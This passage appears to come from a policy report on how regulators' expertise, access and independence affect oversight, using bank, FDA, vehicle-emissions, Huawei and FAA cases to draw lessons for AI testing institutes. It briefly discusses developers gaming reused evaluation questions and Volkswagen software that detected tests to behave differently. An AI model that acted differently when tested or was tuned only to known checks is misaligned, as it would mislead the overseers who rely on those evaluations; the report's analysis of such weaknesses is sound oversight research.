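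*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a 2018 draft, estimates that risky property investments in the district rose by more than seven percentage points of assets by the end of 1985. Over the whole period, the district's thrifts grew 15% to 21% faster than others. Capital absorbs losses, and their core capital fell by about one percentage point of assets. But their reported capital looked slightly better than elsewhere because they made more use of accounting devices that inflated it, so a reader of their own reports could have concluded that they were getting safer.

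The extra risk made failures more likely. In a calculation they call naive, Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused roughly 24 additional failures and cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion. Failed thrifts in the district also cost more to close relative to their size, partly because the authorities left insolvent ones open longer.

Falling oil prices might have caused the same damage in Texas and Louisiana, which had large oil industries. The researchers therefore compared Arkansas with Missouri, a neighbouring state outside the district, since neither relied much on oil. Arkansas thrifts still took on more risk. The researchers found no such increase at commercial banks in the same district, which resembled the thrifts but had other supervisors, so the regional economy is unlikely to explain the change.

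The supervisors who left were not very independent, because the thrifts they supervised owned their employer. But thrifts behaved worse without them, so if the industry had captured these supervisors, the capture was weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

At the beginning of 1986 the board in Washington brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from the other eleven districts for a six-week campaign. They had no previous relationship with the thrifts they visited, yet the rise in risky lending stopped when they arrived. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous calendar year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. So skilled outsiders can find a lot without knowing a firm well. These examiners probably had an easier job than usual, though, because nobody had examined many of the thrifts thoroughly for two or three years.

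The main weakness of this evidence is that the district lost experience and working hours at the same time. Two excellent supervisors could not have covered 500 thrifts, so the results don't show how much worse a full team of beginners would have done. Kandrac and Schlusche also note that Agarwal and colleagues found no link between the number of examiners and leniency. Staff numbers may matter much more when they fall almost to zero than when an agency has enough people to make its visits.

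Problems can go uncorrected because lenient supervisors may see that a bank is failing and still wait, as well as because of a shortage of staff. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that American supervisors foresaw most bank failures with high accuracy. They also compared stricter and more lenient supervision during the global financial crisis, and found that stricter supervision led banks to admit more of their losses and pay out less in dividends, and made closure more likely and faster.

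### The same investigator on the next visit

Kwak's theory of cultural capture implies that inspectors who keep returning to a firm will become easier on it, while McCarty's theory implies that they should learn more about it. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied medical device factories inspected by investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

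One study matched 4,767 inspections with 2,863 later recalls at 2,244 plants from 2000 to 2006. An inspection could end in one of three ways: no action needed, voluntary action by the plant, or official action by the FDA. If inspections work, plants with worse results should have more recalls afterwards.

The researchers used a hazard model, which estimates how likely an event is at each moment, given the time that has passed. Here the event is a recall, and a plant can have more than one. In its standard form, the model is:

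h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

In this formula, h₀(t) is the baseline risk of recall at time t after an inspection. Each x is a characteristic of the plant or the inspection, such as how many products the plant makes or how many times the investigator has been there. Each β measures how much that characteristic raises or lowers the risk. For example, if β is 0.19, one more unit of x multiplies the risk by e^0.19, or about 1.21.

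The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third visit than after the first. The risk therefore rose by about 30% between the second visit and the third.

Inspection results also became less informative as the same investigator returned to a plant. In their appendix, Ball and colleagues estimate that, at the model's baseline level of familiarity, a plant that needed no action had a recall risk about 27% lower than one that faced official action. Each further visit by the same investigator removes about half of that original gap, so the difference is about 14% after one more visit, and after two a clean inspection no longer predicts a lower recall risk.

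The appendix shows no detectable change in how often familiar investigators recommended official action, which is evidence against the idea that they grew too friendly to punish anyone. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, quotes Siemsen's suggestion that familiarity may allow the plant "to relax its standards". A plant's managers can learn where an investigator looks and keep those areas in order, while problems grow elsewhere. They can't anticipate the habits of an investigator on a first visit, which would explain why first visits predict recalls best.

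Testers of AI models face a version of this problem. If an institute uses much the same questions for each new model, a developer can learn what they cover and fix only the weaknesses they reveal. Its models would then score better without becoming much safer, even if nobody at the institute had become lenient.

Return visits were associated with a higher risk of recall when the same investigator had also made the previous inspection, but with a lower risk (about 40% lower in one version of the model) when someone else had. Knowing the plant was apparently useful as long as the contact was not continuous. An agency that can alternate between two teams may therefore not have to choose between testers who know a developer well and testers who keep their distance.

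These estimates have weaknesses. Investigators were not randomly assigned to plants, and they returned more often to plants making the types of device with the strictest approval requirements. Ball and colleagues adjusted for device type and found no sign that a plant's previous result affected how often the same investigator returned. The sample also includes only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits. Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

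The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a 20% reduction, for an extra $800,000 in travel costs, according to INFORMS. The estimate comes from their statistical model because the FDA had not tried the policy. Rotation would be harder to arrange for AI testing. The FDA had more than 200 investigators doing these inspections each year and hundreds of plants to send them to, whereas a testing institute has few specialists in each kind of risk and few leading developers to assign them to.

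Familiarity can also affect whole agencies. For *Of Manners Gentle*, Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) surveyed the agencies that regulated business in Australia. Their research included interviews with officials of 96 agencies, according to their chapter *Corporate Crime and Government Response in Australia*. They found that agencies commonly went to court only as a last resort, and that those socially closer to the companies they regulated tended to prosecute less.

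This comparison is broad but can't establish a cause. An agency that deals with the same few companies every month may be able to persuade them to fix problems without going to court, while one that oversees thousands of companies it doesn't know may have to go to court to get their attention. The first agency could also prosecute less because it has fewer companies to prosecute. AI testing institutes resemble the first agency. If the Australian pattern holds, they will prefer private advice to public criticism, which may or may not make the models safer.

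### Jobs after the agency

The revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it oversees, could make officials more lenient or stricter. On the capture view, officials who hope to work for a company avoid upsetting it. On the opposing view, companies want to hire experts, so ambitious officials enforce the rules vigorously to show their expertise.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, three of the economists who studied the rotation of bank examiners, used published CVs to follow people between American banking regulators and private employers in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014). They found that more officials left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, whereas fewer would be expected to leave at those times if officials were trading leniency for jobs. The economists thought this fitted what they called "regulatory schooling", in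 which work at the agency teaches officials skills that banks will pay for.

The data track the movement of groups of workers, so they can't show whether a particular official was strict with a particular bank. Banks also need more people who understand the rules when enforcement increases, so they might hire from the agency even if the officials they hired had been the lenient ones.

In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied individual trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They linked the lawyers' careers to the results of their cases against companies accused of misstating their accounts. Overall, lawyers who later left for private law firms had enforced more aggressively, which supports the schooling view, but the researchers found some signs of leniency among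 lawyers based in Washington. They could study only cases the SEC had already decided to bring, so their results don't rule out leniency in deciding which companies to pursue.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners at the US patent office granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and to other firms they might have wanted to work for. The extra patents seemed to be of lower quality, which suggests that the examiners were lenient, rather than that they chose to join firms with better inventions.

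The results may conflict because the two groups had different kinds of future employers. The SEC's lawyers sued companies but went to work for law firms, and a law firm has good reason to hire someone who wins hard cases. A patent examiner's future employer may be the company applying for the patent, which gains directly from a lenient decision. So job prospects may make officials stricter or more lenient, depending on whether their next employer values strictness or is harmed by it.

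Government AI testers resemble both groups. Like patent examiners, they may go on to work for the companies whose products they assess. But developers also employ people to attack their own models, and a tester who finds a serious flaw has shown the skill they need. Testers could therefore have a strong incentive to find flaws even where they have little incentive to publicise them. A tester could impress a developer by reporting a flaw privately but annoy it by recommending that a regulator delay the release. A study that counted only the flaws testers found would not detect any reluctance to publicise them or to recommend a delay.

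### Why these studies say little about writing rules

The researchers measured how strictly people applied existing rules or how well they detected violations. Most of their methods depended on the rules staying the same. Duflo and colleagues compared plants that faced identical pollution limits. Agarwal and colleagues studied officials who applied identical rules to the same bank. Kandrac and Schlusche chose federally chartered thrifts because they faced nearly identical regulation in every district, and they consider it a strength of their work that it separates the effect of supervision from that of the rules.

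This evidence therefore concerns the earlier steps between a test and a rule, in which skilled staff learn things that a company's own reports conceal and pass them on accurately. It suggests they can do both if there are enough of them and the company does not control their rewards. But it does not show whether accurate information leads to better rules. Gujarat could have received perfectly accurate readings and kept a badly chosen pollution limit, and the audits would still have counted as a success in these studies.

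Knowledge from inspections could improve rules, but officials' interests could also distort them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi's schooling explanation implies that if officials earn more in the private sector because they understand complicated rules, they have a reason to make the rules more complicated than necessary. An agency could therefore enforce its rules strictly and still write them badly.

Measuring how an agency's own testing affects its rules would require a different comparison, such as one between rules it wrote after doing its own tests and rules on similar subjects for which it relied on industry data. Researchers would also need to judge which rules were better, which is harder than repeating a pollution reading. Agencies that test products have sometimes left records of their findings and the requirements they then wrote, and these records are more relevant to the question than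 counts of violations.

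## Product testing that led to new rules in other industries

Governments changed their rules after tests of steam boilers, polio vaccine, diesel cars and telephone network equipment. In each case, enough documents survive to see how much of what testers learned from access to the products made it into the rules. But these histories have no control group, so they can't show what rules the government would have written without the tests.

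### Steam boilers

Early American steamboats often exploded. In 1824 the boiler of the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the House of Representatives discussed a ban on high-pressure engines but dropped the proposal because the session was nearly over and members had almost no information about boilers.

After another explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the House told the Treasury secretary to investigate. The secretary paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that historians consider this payment the first federal grant for scientific research. Access was easy because the researchers did not need a working steamboat or its owner's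 consent. They worked from 1831 to 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry.

The experiments corrected several mistaken beliefs. The researchers showed that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, though many people thought it did and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, though the usual theory was that it caused a violent surge. They also made suggestions about water gauges and the quality of wrought iron.

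Some useful knowledge came from experience on the rivers. Most boiler explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell and the exposed metal weakened. Boatmen knew that low water and explosions went together but couldn't explain why. A failed bill of 1832 would already have banned raising steam in a stopped boat without enough water in the boiler.

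The Senate passed a safety bill in early 1838, but the House acted only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April and killed about 150 people. The resulting law, the first federal safety regulation, required two boiler inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler. Inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 that boat owners paid them per inspection. Inspections were often careless or fraudulent, much as Gujarat's pollution audits were under a similar arrangement. Even a careful inspector could learn little from looking at the outside of a boiler.

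The Franklin Institute's findings had reached Congress, and Langlois and colleagues think they influenced the law of 1838. But the law contained no technical criteria, so it made little use of the findings. Most people who worked on the rivers didn't know about them, because the institute had published its report in its journal but printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the commissioner of patents included long extracts in a new report and printed 10,000 copies.

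The Steamboat Act of 1852 was much stronger. It set up a government-funded inspection service that could order changes and license engineers and pilots. Once a year, inspectors had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The act capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required good iron plate, enough feed water, and a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it.

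The experiments partly informed these requirements, but they don't explain the timing, because the institute had finished its work 16 years earlier. Explosions kept Congress's attention on the subject. Figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues imply about 400 deaths on the western rivers in 1850 and 1851 alone. The industry also wanted some of the changes. Western boat owners preferred inspections at the government's expense and supported licensing engineers. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped a provision of the 1838 law that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

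Langlois and colleagues also estimated whether the laws reduced explosions. They modelled the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles, allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. After the 1852 act, explosions were about 65% less frequent than the model would otherwise predict (the coefficient was −1.05, and e^−1.05 ≈ 0.35). The 1838 law had no detectable effect.

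The estimate for 1852 rests on only eight years of data after the act. When the researchers tested 1854 and 1856 as false start dates for the law, they still found a drop, though it was less statistically significant, so something else may have contributed. Explosions per person-mile had already fallen by about 90% between 1825 and 1852, partly because of better equipment, such as a pump that kept working while the boat was stopped. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have improved safety more by funding and sharing research than by regulating.

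Officials could also misjudge a technical fix. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the failure of a patented "safety guard" that the Treasury introduced under the 1852 act and that working engineers resisted.

### Polio vaccine

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. If any virus survived, an injection could cause the disease. The Laboratory of Biologics Control, part of the US Public Health Service, tested vaccines and decided which batches, or "lots", manufacturers could sell. It was both a tester and a regulator, unlike today's AI testing institutes.

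In 1954 a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, organised a large field trial of a polio vaccine. The foundation agreed not to use any vaccine until the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government laboratory had all tested it. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that two of the first six lots failed the government's tests in March 1954, and that two more failed the manufacturer's. The government's tests led the foundation's advisers to delay the trial by four weeks, before anyone was hurt.

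The laboratory checked commercial vaccine less strictly. Manufacturers submitted samples and a "protocol", a written record of how they had made and tested each lot. Officials reviewed the protocols but released most lots without completing their own full set of tests. They finished tissue-culture tests, which detect live virus in laboratory-grown cells, on about half the lots and monkey tests on only six.

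On 12 April 1955, the foundation's evaluator announced that the trial had succeeded. Advisers met that day and recommended licensing, the government licensed six companies, and by the end of the next day the laboratory had released 13 lots. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the speed to political pressure and notes that regulators lacked the capacity to check production themselves.

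According to the usual account, Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, tested vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company, and found that three of six batches paralysed monkeys. She told the head of her laboratory, William Workman, who did not pass the warning to the advisers who recommended licensing. If that account is right, the government had skilled staff and access to the vaccine, but failed to get the finding to the people making the decision.

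The Public Health Service's report does not mention Eddy's warning and lists six production lots that had passed both kinds of test before licensing. But Albert Sabin said in a 1986 interview that Eddy had reported live virus in Cutter monkeys, according to an index kept by the National Library of Medicine. Sabin was recalling events from three decades earlier and had developed a rival to Salk's vaccine, but the Public Health Service also had a reason to omit a warning that had been ignored. Both accounts could be true if Eddy's results came from different lots.

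By 21 May, officials had counted 59 paralytic cases among about 409,000 people injected with Cutter's vaccine. Including milder cases, the rate was 17 per 100,000, compared with less than 1 for the other manufacturers combined. The virus also spread to families and neighbours. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* puts the eventual toll at about 164 people paralysed and 10 dead.

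Part of the problem was that a sample can easily miss a small amount of virus. As an invented example, suppose that 100 live particles are scattered at random through 100 litres of vaccine, enough for 100,000 injections. If testers examine v litres with a test that detects any live particle in the sample, the chance that they miss the contamination is about e^−v. They would miss it 37% of the time with one litre and 5% of the time with three. If they missed it, about 100 people could receive live virus. The Public Health Service did conclude that the test needed a large enough sample. It later blamed "fundamental weaknesses" in its own safety tests, according to Time's *Cutter Verdict*.

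The protocols also had the weakness that they covered only the lots a manufacturer wanted to sell, not those it had thrown away. In early May the six companies showed government advisers their full production records, including the failures. The records showed that live virus often survived after the formaldehyde should have killed it. An official who had seen only the successful lots could not have known how unreliable the process was. Similarly, an AI developer could report the final round of safety tests on a model and leave out the failures in earlier rounds.

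On 27 April, a day after a cluster of cases came to light, the government asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and on 7 May it recommended suspending the whole programme. By 27 May all six companies had accepted new requirements, which made sampling more uniform and added tests at two critical points in production, including a tissue-culture test on vaccine taken from the final containers. On 9 June 1955, the Public Health Service replaced the laboratory with a larger Division of Biologics Standards. The new requirements became federal regulations in 1956, whereas the old ones had formally been only guides.

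The new division wanted research on what the companies' tests could detect. It did not plan to spend much effort repeating the tests, because officials thought this "adds little" to safety. By July it had assigned a scientist to each of the six manufacturers' plants. This gave the government a much better view of production, but it also increased the regular contact that, according to Kwak's theory, leads officials to adopt an industry's outlook.

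Vaccine from another company, Wyeth, may also have caused some cases. In June 1955, the Public Health Service called the evidence inconclusive. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* links 37 cases to Wyeth's vaccine and reports that the findings were kept confidential. If that is right, the government rewrote its testing rules without telling the public everything that had gone wrong.

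### Car emissions

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that broke US emissions limits for about seven years, starting with the 2009 model year. It did so even though the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and no company could legally sell a car without an EPA certificate.

In the standard emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

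In addition to the testing of new models, manufacturers had to check cars already in use, and the EPA itself tested a few dozen cars a year. Neither programme found the problem. Testing more cars the same way would probably not have helped, because if the software detected the test, the extra cars would have passed too.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission because anyone could get the cars. Two Volkswagens polluted far more than they should have, and the results led the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to turn on full emissions controls only during official tests, after the agencies demanded an explanation, according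 to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

The agencies' own expertise mattered at this stage. Outsiders had found a discrepancy, which could have had an innocent cause such as a faulty part. Regulators could run more tests, question Volkswagen's engineers and threaten to withhold certificates. But their expertise had not led them to ask the right question on their own.

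A week after announcing the violations, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to look for this kind of software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). It could now test cars in ordinary driving conditions that manufacturers might not anticipate. The agency needed a better way to detect violations rather than a new rule, because the law already banned the software.

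In Europe the law itself changed, and the process began before the Volkswagen scandal. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had tested diesel cars on the road with portable equipment, and by 2011 it had reported that they emitted nitrogen oxides well above the laboratory limit. By then the Commission had also set up a working group to design a legal road test. Representatives of national governments approved the first part of this "real driving emissions" test in May 2015, four months before Volkswagen's admission. This part required measurements on the road but did not yet set a limit that cars had to meet.

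Governments agreed on the on-road limits in October 2015, a few weeks after the scandal broke, and set them looser than the Commission had proposed. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. New models could emit 2.1 times as much on the road from September 2017, or 168 milligrams, and 1.5 times as much from 2020, or 120 milligrams. The Commission's own testing had led to a new type of rule, and the scandal probably made it harder to delay, but governments still weakened the part that would cost carmakers most.

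A 2018 EU law, which took effect in September 2020, also allowed the European Commission itself to test cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Before that, the Commission had depended on national authorities, some of which oversaw carmakers important to their countries' economies.

An AI testing institute that reuses its questions has a similar weakness. It could reduce this weakness by choosing new test conditions without telling the developer and by letting outsiders run tests the institute had not thought of.

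### The Huawei centre

When British telephone companies began buying equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, the government worried that China might use the equipment for spying or sabotage. In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

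Huawei paid for the centre, whose staff could examine the source code of the company's products. This funding seemed to create a risk of capture, and Boeing's practice of paying the employees who certify its aircraft for the American regulator has raised similar worries. A board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, oversaw the work and reported to the national security adviser. Auditors checked each year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. Ernst & Young found no major concern in the audit covered by the board's 2020 report, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

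The board's early reports were fairly reassuring. In 2018 it said for the first time that it could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control. One difficulty was that staff could read Huawei's source code but could not confirm that it matched the software running in British networks. Testers of AI models could have the same difficulty if a developer gives them a version that differs from the one it later releases.

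The board's 2019 report was harsher. The board found "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence" and concluded that Huawei had neither fixed the flaws nor committed to fixing them (Corbett, *UK Officials Find Serious Security Flaws in Huawei Equipment*, 2019). It did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects (Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019), but the equipment could still have been easy for any capable attacker to exploit.

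In its reply, Huawei (2019) claimed that the report confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors" (secret ways in). The board had not gone that far. Failing to find a backdoor in complicated software doesn't prove that none exists. An AI developer could similarly advertise its model by quoting the reassuring part of a critical government test report.

Years of access, unlike a single examination, let the testers compare Huawei's promises with its later products and judge the way it wrote software as well as individual faults. They could also publish unfavourable findings without risking the arrangement, because Huawei needed the government's goodwill to sell in Britain. AI developers can sell in Britain without AISI's approval, so they have less to lose if it stops testing their models.

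These findings did not directly lead to the ban on Huawei. In January 2020, after two critical reports, the government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of new mobile networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The British cyber agency concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, which would make their security much harder to judge. In July the government announced that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and remove existing equipment by 2027. The work of analysing the sanctions helped delay that year's oversight report, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

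The centre's work still mattered to that decision, because without years of studying Huawei's products, the agency would have found it harder to predict the effects of a change of chips. But its experts already knew about the serious defects in January, and the government changed its position only because of the sanctions.

The testers' findings are more likely to have influenced the general security rules that followed. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave network operators new duties. Regulations that took effect in October 2022 set out what operators had to do, and a code of practice added detailed advice that December. Operators must now manage the risks from any supplier, whatever its nationality. The code includes guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre on assessing how suppliers write, build and maintain their software, and the evaluation centre had found fault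 with Huawei in all three areas.

The agency oversaw the testing and advised on the rules, so it is reasonable to think some lessons carried over. But the evidence is mostly that the later text resembles the findings, and the agency knew about attacks on networks from many other sources. The guidance is in the code, which is less binding than the regulations. The 2021 act separately gave ministers the power to order operators to remove a supplier's equipment, and they used it in October 2022 to make the ban on Huawei legally binding.

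### How much the tests changed

The table shows the time between the findings and the change in the rules or, in the EPA's case, in its testing.

| Product | Testers and date of finding | Change that followed | Delay | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Franklin Institute, 1836 | Steamboat Act, 1852 | 16 years | A weak law and more explosions |
| Polio vaccine | Government laboratory, 1954 | New production and testing requirements, May 1955 | About 1 year | Cutter's vaccine paralysed children |
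| Diesel cars, US | University researchers, 2014 | Extra EPA tests, September 2015 | Over 1 year | An investigation by regulators |
| Diesel cars, EU | Joint Research Centre, 2011 | Road-test rules, 2016 | 5 years | Volkswagen's admission, after governments had approved part of the test |
| Network equipment | Huawei's evaluation centre, 2018 | Telecoms security regulations, 2022 | 4 years | American sanctions and the ban on Huawei |

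No test in these cases clearly changed a binding rule by itself. The European road test came closest, because governments had approved its first part before the scandal. Disasters pushed the American government to act on boilers and vaccines, and outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating. Britain had no disaster, but its rules came during a political dispute over Huawei that went well beyond the company's software.

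Disasters mostly affected when governments acted, while tests and company records helped them decide what to require. Even having both did not guarantee a good rule. In 1838 Congress had a recent disaster and the results of five years of experiments to draw on, but it passed a law that gave inspectors no criteria.

How long a new rule took also depended on who had the power to write it. American vaccine officials rewrote their requirements within a month of the first cases because they already had that power. Boiler rules needed an act of Congress, and changes to European road tests needed the agreement of national governments. An AI testing institute that cannot write rules may therefore have to wait for a scandal to get a legislature's attention, even when it understands a danger well. This inference is tentative because it rests on so few examples.

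The vaccine laboratory's earlier history gives some support to the idea that testers who can set standards can do so without a scandal. In 1944 one of its scientists, Margaret Pittman, found a way to infect mice with whooping cough, which made it possible to measure how well a vaccine protected them. *From the Laboratory of Hygiene to CBER* reports that Pittman used the results to set a standard for the vaccine's strength, and that manufacturers began using the test in 1949. It does not mention any disaster that prompted the change.

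The laboratory's research also led to a rule that didn't work well enough. Its scientists found that ultraviolet light seemed to kill a virus that was spreading through blood products, and in April 1949 the laboratory required manufacturers to treat plasma this way. A few years later, its own staff found that some treated plasma still transmitted the disease.

The whooping cough vaccine case is much less famous than the Cutter case, which points to a problem with learning from well-known cases. Historians and journalists write about disasters, so they may overlook tests that improved a rule without one, making disasters look more necessary for better rules than they are. They may also overlook tests that everyone ignored without obvious harm, which makes testing look more influential than it is.

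Suppose that testers make 100 findings that should change a rule, and a disaster follows 10 of them. Governments change the rule in 8 of those 10 cases and in 20 of the other 90. If historians write about all 10 disasters, 2 of the 20 changes made without a disaster, and none of the 70 findings followed by neither a disaster nor a change, readers will know of 12 cases. The rule changed in 10 of those 12 cases, or 83%, but in only 28% of all 100. Disasters will seem to have prompted 8 of the 10 known changes, although they prompted only 8 of all 28.

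These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for boilers, vaccines, cars or telephone networks. To estimate them, a researcher would need a complete list of an agency's findings, compiled before anyone knew which would matter.

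## Dependence and pressure on testers in aviation, banking and other industries

A government testing agency can have full legal power over a product and still misjudge it. Its skilled staff may leave, the manufacturer may control what the agency learns, its managers may come to share the manufacturer's outlook, or a politician may want a different result. American agencies responsible for aircraft, banks, consumer products and nuclear plants have had all of these problems, and later investigations revealed much of what happened inside the agencies.

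### Why aircraft makers check their own designs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an American-made airliner before any company can sell it. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of its work to outsiders called designees, and it has done so for more than 50 years. Many designees work for the manufacturer, which pays them while they act for the government. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

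Cost is one reason for delegation. The Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), counted about 7,500 designees and only 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service. But the committee, five experts appointed by the transportation secretary after two 737 MAX crashes, thought more money would not remove the need for delegation. FAA engineers often come from industry and fall further behind the latest technology the longer they work for the government, while designees who work on the product every day stay up to date. Delegating routine work also frees the FAA's own engineers to work on whatever is new or dangerous. Designees may not approve unproven technology or exempt a manufacturer from a rule. Regulators in Canada and Europe also delegate.

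If that argument is right, a regulator cannot match the industry's knowledge by hiring. But delegation may cause some of the ignorance it is meant to make up for. An international team that reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA found that the agency's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess the aircraft because they had too little involvement. Engineers who check fewer designs learn less, which gives the agency more reason to delegate the next one.

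Under the older system of delegation, the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme, fully in place by 2009, that authorises whole companies, which then choose and manage their own designees. Boeing had about 1,500. Its managers passed the designees' certification questions to the FAA, which spared the agency many enquiries but also meant that a designee with a concern usually had to take it to Boeing first.

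Manufacturers had a say in how much certification work the FAA delegated to them. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification, and the FAA set up an advisory committee co-chaired by one of its own staff and someone from Boeing's delegation programme. After the committee reported, the FAA expanded delegation. Boeing had relevant expertise, but it was helping to decide how closely the government would examine its work.

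### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

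Democratic staff of the House committee spent 18 months on the case and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. The records show that important facts did not get outside Boeing. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed to the plan. Designees later asked whether one faulty sensor could trigger the software, and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly.

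The House committee found no evidence that any of the four designees who knew about the ten-second result told the FAA. It also acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share the result and that some of the designees broke no rule by staying silent. The FAA had designed a system that allowed its own representatives to keep a safety problem from it.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing could not easily have filled the gap. It had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and there were more than 60 designees for every government engineer. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The Special Committee gives a different starting figure, 35 of 93, but agrees that the FAA delegated more as it grew more confident in the design.

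The FAA kept responsibility for approving the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years and delegated it to Boeing only late in the process. Its engineers didn't understand MCAS even while they had full authority over it, so delegation alone doesn't explain why the FAA missed the danger. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general, who explained that the FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes to an older aircraft were significant and did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not listed it as one of them.

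In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surfaces at low speed. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA pilots who flew the MAX that summer knew about the redesign, but the officials who agreed to Boeing's request did not learn of it until after the first crash. The FAA began asking detailed questions in January 2019. Its staff then wrote a report concluding that nobody could have fully understood MCAS from the safety assessment Boeing had submitted. Managers were still reviewing the report when the second aircraft crashed.

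A testing institute could make the same mistake with an AI model. If a developer describes a new version as a minor update, the institute may repeat its old tests and never look at the part that changed. Skilled staff and full access to the model would not help unless somebody had a reason to doubt the description.

### Overruled experts and pressured designees

Even when FAA engineers understood a problem, their managers sometimes sided with Boeing. Agency specialists objected to how Boeing protected the MAX's rudder cables and to a change in the lightning protection of another Boeing aircraft, the 787. Managers overruled them both times. More expertise would not have helped in these two cases, because the agency didn't take the advice of the experts it already had.

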